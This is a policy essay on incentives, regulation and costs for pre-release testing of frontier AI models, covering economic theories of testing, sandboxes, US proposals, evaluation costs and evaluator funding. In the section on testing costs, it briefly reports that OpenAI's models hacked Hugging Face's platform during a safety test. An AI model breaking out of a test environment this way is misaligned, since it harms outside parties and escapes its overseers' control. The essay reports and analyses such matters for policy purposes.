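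Few people would release a product with a 50% chance of disaster, but the threshold is that high only because the damages in this example are low. If a developer had to pay 99 times one period's profit, the threshold would be 1%.

Choi and colleagues compare what the two developers do with what would maximise their joint profit, so "insufficient entry" means too little entry for the developers' own good. It may be good for everyone else. When the possible harm is large enough and the two periods count about equally, society is best off if both developers wait. In the insufficient-entry example, this holds once the harm from an unsafe release exceeds about 1.2 times the total value of a safe model to developers and customers over one period. Free riding would then cost the developers money but protect the public, whereas a race to the bottom would be bad for both.

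This result does not prove that developers underfund pre-release tests. In the game, the only drawback of testing is the delay. Every developer that waits gets a test of fixed quality, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out decisions about how much to invest in safety. They call the test "beta testing", but it works more like an internal check than a limited release to users. Its result stays private, so no developer can free ride on another's test. In fact, a developer that waits for its rival to release does more pre-release testing than one that releases alongside it.

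The race to the bottom is more relevant to regulators because it shows that competition can lead developers to skip a test whose only drawback is delay, even when both would be better off running it. Having to pay for the test would give them another reason to skip it. But a regulator who only subsidised the test would not solve the main problem, which is that the developers in this game are worried about losing the market.

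Two assumptions make early release look safer than it may be. The first is that a developer can withdraw an unsafe model after one period, which isn't possible if it has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. The second is that everyone learns quickly whether a release was safe. A terrorist might take years to use what he learned from a model, and investigators might never trace the attack back to the model.

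Other recent work suggests that competition can make developers less careful, though how much depends on the setting. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a theoretical analysis by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, in which the outcome depends on incentives, market structure and public policy. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who fell behind turned to less safe development. Neither study measures how much testing real developers skip.

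### When private motives are enough

Developers do run tests, and OpenAI gave SecureBio unusually deep access to GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers' self-interested reasons for doing this include avoiding lawsuits, protecting their reputations, satisfying demanding customers and improving their products. Each of these motives is stronger for some kinds of evidence than for others.

Liability gives a developer a reason to find dangers before they hurt anyone. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) showed that this rule can give companies the right incentive to learn about their risks, since a company that pays for all the harm also gets the full benefit of avoiding it.

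Liability is a weaker incentive to test for disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Lawyers and economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It is one of the limits of liability, which *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) compares with regulation and corrective taxes. Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets and its model could cause $1 trillion of harm. A test that lowers the chance of this disaster by 1 in 10,000 is worth $100 million to society, but it saves the developer only $10 million in expected damages. If the test costs $20 million, liability alone won't give the developer enough reason to run it.

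Damages equal to the full harm can also be too high, because a developer doesn't collect all the benefits of its model and might hold back a product worth releasing if it had to pay for all the harm. Choi and colleagues calculate that the liability should equal the harm divided by 1 + C, where C is the customers' gain divided by the developer's profit. If customers gain twice as much as the developer earns, the developer should pay a third of the harm. Even a perfect liability rule wouldn't reward a developer for what its rivals learn from its tests, because liability covers only harm from the developer's own model.

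Customers push developers to fix the faults that customers notice. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has also created strong incentives to build better tools for alignment, which means making models behave as intended. *Don't rely on a race to the top* agrees in part, since unreliable models annoy customers, and once one developer finds a fix, its competitors have to catch up.

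These are good reasons to expect plenty of testing for reliability, but much weaker reasons to expect testing for biological weapons risks. Most of the people who would suffer from an attack aren't the ones choosing which model to buy. A company that uses GPT-5.6 Sol to write software loses nothing when the model answers a stranger's dangerous question, and it might prefer looser safeguards if stricter ones sometimes blocked its own work.

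Reputation gives a developer a little more reason to be careful, because causing a disaster would also lose it customers who had not been harmed. But a disaster might also bring tighter rules for the whole industry, so part of the benefit of one developer's caution goes to its rivals, who can free ride on it. Public credit for testing may help too, at least when the test is cheap. In Bergstrom and colleagues' experiment, naming the donors raised the share of eager volunteers from 22% to 36% when helping cost $1. When it cost $4, the share rose only from 15% to 19%, a difference that could be due to chance.

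Developers' most dependable motive for testing is probably the wish for a better product, because they keep most of the benefit. A developer that wants to sell a coding assistant has to measure how well it finds bugs, and the same test provides some evidence of whether it could help a hacker. Regulators can expect to find a lot of such evidence. Developers have much less commercial reason to spend months watching novices try to make a virus.

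Private motives may also be enough when tests are cheap. Tech Policy Press' *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* argues that testing costs little compared with training, which forecasts put at $1 billion for a single model by 2027, and that such a small burden would hardly slow well-funded companies. This is a fair point about whether they can afford to test, but a developer deciding whether to run a test will compare the test's cost with its own gain from the result, not with the cost of training.

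The volunteer's dilemma shows how much this ratio matters. If the test that is worth $5 million to each developer cost $500,000 instead of $3 million, the chance that none of five developers would run it would fall from 53% to about 6%. The test also has to be quick, because a two-month delay could be very expensive for a developer that expects a rival to release next week, even if the test itself is cheap.

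Private motives are therefore most likely to be enough when a test is cheap and quick, and when the developer would pay for most of the harm or lose customers over it. They are least likely to be enough for expensive research on rare disasters. The Future of Life Institute found that only one of seven developers had a controlled trial of human uplift, which is consistent with this pattern but doesn't prove that the other six were free riding. Some may have thought the trial wasn't worth its cost, or may have run one without disclosing the result.

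A shortfall in evidence does not always mean that the developer should do more. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2025), in *Regulation and Responsible Innovation*, point out that a company that investigates possible harms early uses resources it could have spent on innovation. They find that in some cases the efficient solution is for the regulator to do all the investigating.

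## What happens when a regulator orders the experiment

A regulator who thinks developers test too little could order them to test more. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) work out the best form of such an order.

Their theory covers two periods and one developer with a finished AI model. In the first period, the developer can release the model to everyone or only to a limited group. In the second, it can expand the release or withdraw the model. Using the model may harm people who never chose to use it, for instance by helping fraudsters, and the total harm grows with the number of users. At the start, nobody knows how large the harm is. The developer is more optimistic about it than society is. The regulator shares society's view and can't observe what the developer believes.

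Guerreiro and colleagues treat this as an honest disagreement in which neither side has evidence yet, so the developer isn't hiding any. AI researchers disagree in a similar way. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about the dangers of AI, while Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with him, considers such fears overblown.

### How many people should try it first

A beta test can give both sides evidence. The chance that a test with µ users reveals how harmful the AI model is equals

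π(µ) = (µ/κ)^α

as long as µ is below κ, the number of users at which the test is certain to give an answer. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, so each additional user adds less than the one before. If κ is 1,000,000 and α is 0.5, a test with 10,000 users has a 10% chance of giving an answer, and one with 250,000 users has a 50% chance. The larger test has 25 times as many users but only five times the chance of success.

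The harm during the test is proportional to µ, so testing on those 250,000 users would do 25 times as much harm as testing on 10,000. Suppose society expects each test user to cause $100 more harm than benefit. Suppose also that a successful test has a 40% chance of showing that the AI model is safe enough to release, and that releasing it would then be worth $100 million. Without an answer, the regulator would keep the model off the market. A successful test is therefore worth $40 million on average.

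| Test users | Chance of an answer | Expected value of the answer | Expected net harm during the test | Gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | $4 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| 40,000 | 20% | $8 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| 160,000 | 40% | $16 million | $16 million | 0 |
| 250,000 | 50% | $20 million | $25 million | –$5 million |

The best test has 40,000 users. If B is the value of a successful test and c is the net harm per user, the best size is

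µ* = κ [αB / (cκ)]^(1/(1 − α))

or κ if that is smaller. On these assumptions it is always worth testing an AI model that is too risky to release, because the first few users reveal so much for so little harm.

That depends heavily on α being below 1. The assumption seems reasonable for harms from ordinary use, such as bad medical advice, which a few thousand users would soon run into. It fits rare misuse poorly. If one user in 100 million would try to build a weapon, a test with 10,000 users has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including such a person, and doubling the number of users only doubles the chance. The information then grows in proportion to the number of users, just as the harm does. In the example, each user would add $40 of information and $100 of harm, so no beta test would be worth running.

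Guerreiro and colleagues mention red teaming as another way to find risks but leave it out of their analysis for simplicity. For weapons risks, red teaming is probably the more important kind of test to order, along with controlled trials of what novices can do with a model's help.

### Why a tax on the harm falls short

Economists' usual remedy for harm to others is a Pigouvian tax. Like strict liability, it makes whoever causes the harm pay for it.

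Suppose a full release would earn the developer a profit of 5, which is also what the product is worth to its customers. Society thinks there is a 40% chance that the release will cause harm of 20, so it expects harm of 8 and would rather the developer held back. The developer thinks the chance is 10%, so it expects harm of 2.

The regulator now announces a tax equal to whatever harm occurs. Both sides agree the bill would be 20 if things went wrong. But the developer expects to pay only 2, which leaves it with an expected gain of 3, so it goes ahead with the release. A developer that shared society's beliefs would have expected to lose 3 and held back. The tax therefore deters cautious developers but not optimistic ones. Limited liability weakens the tax further, since no developer can pay more than it has.

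The regulator could instead charge the expected harm of 8 in advance. That would stop the release in this example, but it wouldn't produce a test of the right size. Suppose the tax makes the developer bear the full $100 of net harm for each user in the earlier beta test. The developer thinks a successful test has an 80% chance of clearing its model, while society's estimate is 40%. It therefore values a successful test at $80 million instead of $40 million, and chooses 160,000 users. By society's estimate, a test of that size brings no net gain.

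To correct for this, the regulator would have to add a charge that depended on how optimistic the developer was. The developer would then have a reason to pretend it believed in the same 40% chance as everyone else, since that would eliminate the added charge.

### Release or test, then approve or withdraw

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule instead. The regulator first asks whether the expected benefits of fully releasing an AI model exceed the expected harm, given what society knows now. If they do, the developer may release the model to everyone. If they don't, the developer may release it only as a test, and the regulator limits the number of users, to 40,000 in the example.

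After the test, the regulator either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the model. Approval depends on both how much harm the test found and how much doubt remains. If the test was inconclusive, the model stays off the market because the original reason for caution still applies.

This works even if the regulator doesn't know the developer's beliefs, because every developer in the theory is at least as optimistic as society and so wants a test at least as large as the one the regulator wants. A developer that sees a 50% chance of good news and one that sees an 80% chance will both use all 40,000 places. Under a tax, each would choose its own number. The second stage works the same way, since any developer will willingly release whatever the regulator approves.

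The regulator also doesn't have to make promises it may later want to break. It does what seems best at each stage.

A tax could achieve the same result if it took all the revenue of any developer that departed from the right number of users, but such a tax would in effect be a limit. The advantage comes from setting the number directly instead of setting a price and letting developers respond to it.

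Guerreiro and colleagues prove that the rule produces the best possible outcome in their theory, as measured by society's beliefs. If the developer turns out to be right about the risk, the rule will have delayed a valuable product. Using society's beliefs is reasonable because nobody can tell in advance which side is right, but it means the proof can't settle the argument between an optimistic developer and a worried regulator.

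The proof also treats the AI model as fixed. In an earlier version of the paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), the developer chooses how novel to make its algorithm, and the harm from more novel algorithms is more uncertain. Testing and approval do not guarantee an efficient outcome in that version, because the developer can choose the wrong degree of novelty before testing begins. This seems closer to the situation of frontier developers, who decide how capable a model to train long before a regulator sees it.

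Finally, the rule depends on being able to withdraw the model. If a release is permanent, a test can't lead to a better decision later, and the regulator can only allow the release or forbid it. Developers that publish their models' weights put regulators in this position.

Guerreiro and colleagues think charges are sometimes as good as limits or better. They expect liability to work well when developers know much more about the risks than regulators do, the two sides mostly agree about those risks, and courts can trace harm to its source. They think the United States' reliance on lawsuits after the fact makes sense if the industry is seen that way, while Europe's approach is closer to their own rule.

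### Who pays for the order, and who learns from it

The theory includes only one developer, so no rival can learn from its test. Suppose the result would be worth another $20 million to rivals. A successful test would then be worth $60 million, and the best test size would rise from 40,000 users to 90,000. But if the developer keeps the result secret, rivals gain nothing and the best size is again 40,000. A regulator therefore needs to know who will see the result before deciding how large a test to order.

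An order to test doesn't make the result public. The developer has the data, and the regulator may receive it in confidence, whereas in the theory everyone can see the signal from a successful test. The regulator may then order a rival with a similar AI model to run much the same experiment. If five developers each had to test on 40,000 people, the tests would involve 200,000 people and an expected net harm of $20 million, and all five developers might learn the same thing.

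The order changes who bears the burden of testing. The developer gives up most of its sales while the test runs and has to set up and monitor the test. The test users bear any harm to themselves, and the people around them bear some of the remaining harm. Users who know about the risk will pay less for the product, so the developer bears some of that burden through a lower price.

Users may not know about the harm, though. Guerreiro and colleagues give the example of people who rely on a chatbot because it saves effort, without noticing what this does to their memory. They pay the full price and suffer the harm anyway, so the developer has even less reason to hold back. The two-stage rule still works, because the regulator counts harms that users overlook.

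Guerreiro and colleagues leave out the fixed costs of testing, such as writing the software that tracks what users do. These costs matter a good deal in the example, where even the best test produces a gain of only $4 million. If setting up the test cost more than that, society would be better off with no test and no release. The developer and the regulator would disagree about which models weren't worth testing. A small company might also abandon a useful product because it couldn't afford a test that a large company could easily pay for.

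### When releasing is the way to learn

A limited release makes sense as an experiment only if people learn something from it that they couldn't learn in a laboratory or by waiting. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows how much the case for a limited release depends on this condition.

In his main case, people discover harm only by using the AI, and the chance of discovering it rises in proportion to use. Suppose full use brings a benefit of 5 in each of two equally weighted periods, and a harm of 20 in each period if the AI is dangerous. A regulator who sees a 28% chance of danger expects a harm of 5.6 per period, which is more than the benefit. If use could reveal nothing about the danger, the regulator would block the release.

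But full use for one period would show whether the AI is safe. If the regulator can undo the release, the expected loss in the first period is only 0.6. There is a 72% chance that the AI proves safe and brings a benefit of 5 in the second period, which is worth 3.6 on average. The release is therefore worth 3 overall, even though the regulator started out pessimistic. With these numbers, it is worth trying as long as the chance of danger is below 40%.

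If nobody can undo the release, the same regulator should begin at about 43% of full use, and the gamble is worth only about 0.2. A more optimistic regulator, who puts the danger at 20%, would allow full use if there were nothing to learn, but should begin at about two thirds of full use when there is. So when a release is permanent, the chance to learn leads a pessimistic regulator to allow more use at first and an optimistic one to allow less.

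Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, recommend that industries adopt a transformative technology slowly at first and speed up as confidence grows, because some of them may be unable to switch back if a disaster strikes. In their theory, people learn about the danger as time passes, however widely they use the technology, so there is no need to release it in order to learn. For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology will eventually cause a disaster, and that if it will, the disaster has about a 10% chance of arriving each year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming falls to about 8%.

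Acemoglu and Lensman find, surprisingly, that a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly if its potential damage is large and grows with its abilities. Faster improvement makes the eventual benefits so large that a short delay sacrifices relatively little, and it also makes a disaster more damaging. They also suggest that if regulators can't set a separate tax for each industry, it may help to ban the technology where it could do the most harm until the risk has fallen.

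They say they assumed, mostly for simplicity, that learning doesn't depend on use. The assumption is doubtful for something like AI in schools, where the harm depends on how students and teachers adapt. Gans similarly says that laboratory evidence is most reliable if the technology behaves in the laboratory as it does in the world. But when the worry is nerve agents, waiting and testing are better than releasing an AI model, because chemists can check its answers without giving the public access to it.

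Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, assume that the regulator doesn't know how the developer learns, and look for the rule that does best in the worst case. The danger they identify is "weak optimism", in which the developer becomes just confident enough to continue when a regulator with the same evidence would stop.

Suppose that continuing brings a benefit of 5 if the technology is safe. If it is unsafe, continuing causes harm of 20, of which the developer bears only 5. The developer will continue whenever it thinks the chance of danger is below 50%, but continuing benefits society on average only below 20%. A few months without an accident might lower the developer's estimate from 45% to 35%, which is still far above society's limit. This pattern is likely when disasters are rare and sudden, like the battery fires on Boeing's 787.

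Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a hard limit on how far the developer may go, with no additional tax on experiments below it. The developer can stop earlier if it gets bad news, but it must stop at the limit however confident it is. The regulator can raise the limit only in response to its own evidence, because it can't trust the developer's confidence. In the 2025 revision of their paper, they found that this is the only robust rule a regulator can carry out without committing to it in advance.

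*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) compares bans, taxes and liability when two competing technologies may each be harmful and people learn about the harm only through use. It finds that taxing a harmful technology does at least as well as banning it, because the technology can still improve until its benefits outweigh the harm. It also finds that banning research on the technology does worse than banning its use.

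He also finds a problem with acting only on proven harm. If a regulator taxes the technology known to be harmful, some users will move to the other one, whose risks nobody has established. An order to test could have a similar effect if it covered only some developers. Customers might avoid an AI model with published faults and choose an untested rival.

Gans assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about the risk, and Guerreiro and colleagues say this is why taxes work in his model but fail in theirs. So the choice between charges and limits depends largely on how much developers and regulators disagree. Opinions differ widely on the most extreme risks from AI. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a study in which the 25th and 75th percentile forecasts differed by a factor of about 100. This disagreement favours limits for disasters, though charges may still be better for everyday harms that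 both sides can measure.

### Experiments by choice and by order

In April 2026 Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model to a restricted group under the name Project Glasswing. Guerreiro and colleagues now cite Glasswing as an example of a company holding back a product to learn about risks to society. They recall that people often thought this implausible when they first presented their theory.

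Glasswing is a fair answer to the claim that companies would never run such an experiment, but it is only one case, and Anthropic acted without an order. Participants also used the model to find security flaws in software, so learning about risk wasn't the only purpose. The theory also predicts that a developer that tests voluntarily will tend to include more users than would be best for society, because it ignores some of the harm. Checking this prediction against Glasswing would require an estimate of the harm each participant might have caused.

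Regulators have more experience with sandboxes, which let companies try out products under supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced one for financial products in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since followed. American and German transport authorities run similar programmes for self-driving vehicles.

Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes where developers can build and test AI systems before selling them, and Article 60 covers tests of high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. Guerreiro and colleagues see these provisions as close to the limits in their theory.

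The resemblance is fairly loose. Developers apply to join a sandbox, whereas the two-stage rule would force the riskiest products into one. The sandboxes are also mainly useful to companies with a particular application, such as software that screens job applicants, while frontier models fall under the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models. When a sandbox project ends, the authority's report on it becomes public only if both the developer and the authority agree, so the results can remain a club good even if a government supervised the whole experiment.

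In *Regulatory Sandboxes*, Allen (2025) finds that after ten years of financial sandboxes, there is little evidence on whether their usual combination of relaxed rules and official guidance is good policy. The available studies suggest that sandboxes help participating companies, but don't show whether they improve regulation or benefit anyone else. Relaxing rules is also nearly the opposite of what Guerreiro and colleagues recommend, since their sandbox restricts a company that would otherwise have released its product to everyone.

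In September 2025 the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that comes closer to an order, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers from deploying the most advanced AI models unless they took part. Violators would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

This resembles the first stage of the two-stage rule, but the second stage is weaker because the ban depends only on whether the developer takes part in the programme. If a model did badly, officials would learn about the danger and could warn Congress, but a developer that had cooperated would have no duty to withdraw the model.

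### A gate that depends on the agency's staff

Unlike a real agency, the regulator in these theories always has enough staff and can judge each AI model immediately and at no cost.

OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, published in June 2026, would require the most capable models to go through a CAISSI evaluation before public release, once the agency had enough expertise and staff. CAISSI could recommend changes but couldn't block a release. The developer would have to disclose the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISSI missed its legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

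In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) reviewed the blueprint line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She concluded that the gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity" (CAISI is the agency's earlier name). The gate is weakest when the agency is busiest, because the agency is then most likely to miss the deadline.

Suppose CAISSI can finish 12 evaluations a year and developers submit 20 models. If developers can release a model once the deadline passes, eight models go out without a finished evaluation, and a developer with something to hide would have a reason to submit when the agency is overloaded. If developers must wait for the evaluation, the year ends with eight models in the queue, an eight-month backlog. Some of those models would probably be harmless, and their developers would have a legitimate complaint.

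As a compromise, Khan suggests that a missed deadline should lead to a time-limited extension instead of an automatic release. That would help an agency through a temporary rush, but not one that is permanently too small. The first stage of the two-stage rule could help more, because it lets low-risk models skip the test and frees staff to work on the others. OpenAI's blueprint partly does this by covering only the most capable models and setting thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation.

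She is more worried by the lack of a power to block a release. She thinks disclosure and later liability may be enough for most harms, but not for a catastrophe, since neither would undo it. Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic proposed an arrangement modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. That is much closer to the second stage that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend. It would also make the agency's staffing even more important, because a mistaken refusal could keep a useful product off the market.

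More staff wouldn't solve everything. Khan points out that the blueprint calls for evaluations of whether humans could lose control of an AI model and of how far AI is speeding up its own development, but nobody has an accepted way to measure either. In the earlier formula, the chance of an answer may be close to zero however large the test is. Ordering such a test would impose costs without producing much evidence, so the money might be better spent on developing the method first.

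She also questions the plan to certify private companies as assessors. This helps when a government has more assessments than it can handle, but there are only about five frontier developers, so it might be quicker for officials to do the work themselves. They would need experts who have worked at frontier laboratories, and the agency would have to compete for them with the companies whose models it was testing. Khan thinks hiring these experts would be harder than getting enough computing power, because running a finished model takes much less computing power than training one.

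## What testing costs and who pays for it now

An agency needs money to hire testers and run models, and the amount depends on the kind of test. Some cost a few hundred dollars to run, while others require months of experts' time or a computing centre secured against foreign spies.

### What goes into the price

Most published prices are for computing power. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compared nine models as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, such as browsing websites, writing code or serving customers. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost at about $40,000 for 21,730 attempts, or just under $2 each. Running one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) costs a median of roughly $800, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026).

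PaperBench, a more expensive benchmark from OpenAI, requires an agent to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. With OpenAI's older o1 model, the fees came to about $400 a paper, and having a second model mark the work cost another $66. Including processor rental, one evaluation costs about $9,500.

A single evaluation can mislead, because an agent that succeeds at a task once may fail the next time. On one customer-service benchmark, the success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed in all eight runs. Eight runs of PaperBench would cost about $76,000, and eight runs of the leaderboard's whole comparison about $320,000. Regulators have good reason to want repeated runs, because a criminal may need an agent to succeed only once in eight tries, while a hospital needs it to succeed every time, and a single run reveals little about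 whether it can do either.

Spending more doesn't guarantee better evidence. Hugging Face cites a web-browsing benchmark on which one agent cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while another cost $171 and scored 42%. Testers can shorten simple question-and-answer tests enough to cut the computing by at least 99% and still rank the models in nearly the same order. For tests of agents, the best reductions so far are only two- to three-and-a-half-fold.

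Experts' time can cost far more than computing. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, built RE-Bench, a benchmark of seven AI research tasks with a limit of eight hours each. The processors for one run through all seven cost $140 to $840 to rent. A score means little unless the tester knows how well people do, so METR also collected 71 attempts by human experts. Those attempts represent up to 568 hours of skilled work, which at an assumed $150 an hour would cost up to about $85,000, or roughly 100 times the highest rental cost of a run.

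Prices for trials with human participants are harder to find, but the number of participants gives some idea of the cost. Active Site's laboratory trial had 153 novices. If pay, supplies and supervision came to $5,000 per person, the trial would have cost $765,000, not counting design and analysis.

Testing a model's hacking ability can require buying information about unpublished software flaws. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, describes a request to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious flaws of this kind. Canal said his team would have to pay $50,000 to $100,000 for each flaw, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million. One frontier developer suggested letting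 its model look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would be cheaper but would mean probing software that people depend on.

Some tests also need a secure place to run the model. In *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, the Federation of American Scientists estimates that a government cluster for testing frontier models would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 Meta used to train one of its Llama models. The expensive part is protecting the cluster, because it would hold copies of the models that foreign governments might try to steal. The proposal estimates that setting up a much larger version of CAISI, including this cluster, would cost $155 million to $275 million.

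Weak containment also adds to the cost of testing, and outsiders can bear part of it, as Hugging Face did. In July 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI's models had hacked the platform, which hosts AI models and data, during a safety test.

Access to an unreleased model is the hardest input to price because only the developer can supply it. Some testers told Axios that they now get days of access instead of weeks. They often share a single connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Under these limits, a tester can't run a long benchmark eight times, however much money it has.

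### What sharing saves

A test costs F to build and r for each run. If k testers each build their own version and run it on the same m models, they spend k(F + mr) in total. If they share the test but each run it themselves, they spend F + kmr. If one tester runs it on all m models and shares the results, the total falls to F + mr.

Suppose five testers each want to examine ten models. One option is a hacking test that costs $10,000 to run and uses 20 unpublished flaws, which cost $75,000 each. The other is a trial with novices, which costs $100,000 to design and $800,000 per model to carry out.

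| | Hacking test | Trial with novices |
|---|---|---|
| Building cost | $1.5 million | $0.1 million |
| Cost of each run | $10,000 | $800,000 |
| Total if everyone works alone | $8 million | $40.5 million |
| Total if they share the test | $2 million | $40.1 million |
| Total if they share the results | $1.6 million | $8.1 million |

Sharing the hacking test saves three quarters of the money, because most of the expense is in building it. Sharing the trial's design saves only 1%, because the expense is in running the trial, so nearly all the savings from trials like this come from sharing results.

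If a tester recruited the group without AI help only once to save money, and compared every later model with it, the comparison would become less reliable each time. Internet searches also improve, and people who sign up in a different year may differ in other ways.

Testers already waste money by working alone. Hugging Face describes a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist each paying to run much the same benchmarks on much the same models. They can't reuse one another's work because each publishes a single score without the records behind it. If the first tester published its full records, the next could spend its money on new variations of the test.

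Some duplication is useful, though. A regulator that relies on a developer's own score should want somebody else to check it, and four independent runs give a better estimate of an agent's reliability than one. The waste is that four groups each pay for a run and nobody can combine the results.

The cost of building a test also recurs when models become too capable for it or its questions leak. The hacking test would become outdated especially fast, because software makers would fix the flaws once they learned of them. If the testers kept the flaws secret to protect their $1.5 million investment, they would leave the software's users exposed to attack.

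### What developers pay, in money and in kind

Developers pay for their own tests, which cost little compared with training a frontier model. Hugging Face points out that many academics can't afford such tests, since a single run of one agent benchmark can cost more than a graduate student's yearly travel budget.

Developers also turn to outside companies. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it was working on an arrangement with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, that would cover evaluations and adversarial testing.

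Developers make much of their contribution in kind. That same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay that developers bring outside evaluators into their laboratories. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* connects this essay with an arrangement that Anthropic announced on 15 October. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged documents or details of the models' architecture. OpenAI has promised a similar approach.

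METR is the only organisation with this much access. Anthropic is building a three-tier system. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, and its assignment is limited to reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report. The tiers also differ in how freely evaluators may publish.

The laptops and desks are cheap, but METR could not have bought the chance to ask Anthropic's staff how they trained a model and where they think its safeguards are weak. That access is a more valuable contribution than most grants, but the developer can withdraw it.

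Anthropic says its evaluators must be financially and operationally independent of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But Anthropic still chooses them. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." He blames short testing windows and limited access on the same problem. A tester that takes no money from a developer can still lose its work if the developer withdraws access.

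Anthropic compares the arrangement with banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The depth of access is similar, but a bank's regulator chooses the examiners, and the bank can't end the arrangement when it dislikes their findings.

The EU's Code of Practice calls for developers of models with systemic risk to give external evaluators free access for testing (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). This makes access depend less on developers' goodwill, but evaluators still have to find money for their own staff.

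Developers can also donate credits, which let a tester run their models without paying the usual fees. Credits could cover most of the cost of a benchmark like PaperBench, and they probably cost the developer less than their face value. But one developer's credits can't be used to test another's models. The companies that gave the most will be the cheapest to study for a tester that relies on credits, so a regulator may end up with little evidence on the companies that gave nothing.

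### Donors

Charitable money can pay for work that no developer has ordered. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, studies how outsiders could audit frontier developers. It plans some pilot audits but doesn't intend to become a large auditor. Kahn reported that at its launch AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of operations. The full budget would be about $464,000 per person per year, including everything from salaries to computing.

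According to Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI*, none of AVERI's named funders is a frontier developer, and no donor provides most of its money. But AVERI accepts gifts from current and former employees of frontier developers, provided they aren't executives, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered it credits.

Brundage sees the employees' gifts as a good sign, because these donors know the companies from the inside and still want more scrutiny. That's plausible, although some of the employees may hold shares in them. Another donor, the AI Underwriting Company, sells insurance and writes standards for AI, so it could gain business if audits became common. Relying on donors with competing interests is probably safer for AVERI than depending on any one of them.

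Donors have also paid for tests that governments went on to use. In November 2023 the grant-maker Coefficient Giving invited proposals for new benchmarks of AI agents. Among those it funded were LAB-Bench, which covers skills used in biology research, and Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The British and American government institutes both used them to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, so two governments and two developers benefited from tests that one donor had funded.

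LAB-Bench also shows that a donor who pays for a test may have to pay for a harder one before long. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched or beat human performance in two of the benchmark's five categories, and Coefficient Giving soon asked for harder tests.

The main weakness of charitable funding is that donors decide what to test for. Coefficient Giving, for example, requested tests of agents' abilities that could contribute to a global catastrophe. That is a reasonable priority, but those tests would be of little use to a regulator worried about bad medical advice. The field also seems to depend heavily on a few donors. Coefficient Giving helps to fund AVERI too, and it is the main funder of Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, including the budgets of the government institutes.

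### Two government institutes

CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its whole budget would pay for two and a half of the $4 million tests in the earlier example.

Britain spends much more on AISI than the US spends on CAISSI, though reports differ on how much. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts AISI's budget at about eight times CAISSI's, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at almost six times. The ratios differ mostly because the two reports count CAISSI's budget differently. ABC News counts only the $10 million from Congress, which implies about $80 million for AISI. Transformer adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which brings CAISSI's budget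 to $15 million and implies a little under $90 million for AISI.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff, and Transformer estimates that its total staff is more than three times CAISSI's. The difference shows in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models, which list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISSI found. CAISSI may have found some and reported them privately.

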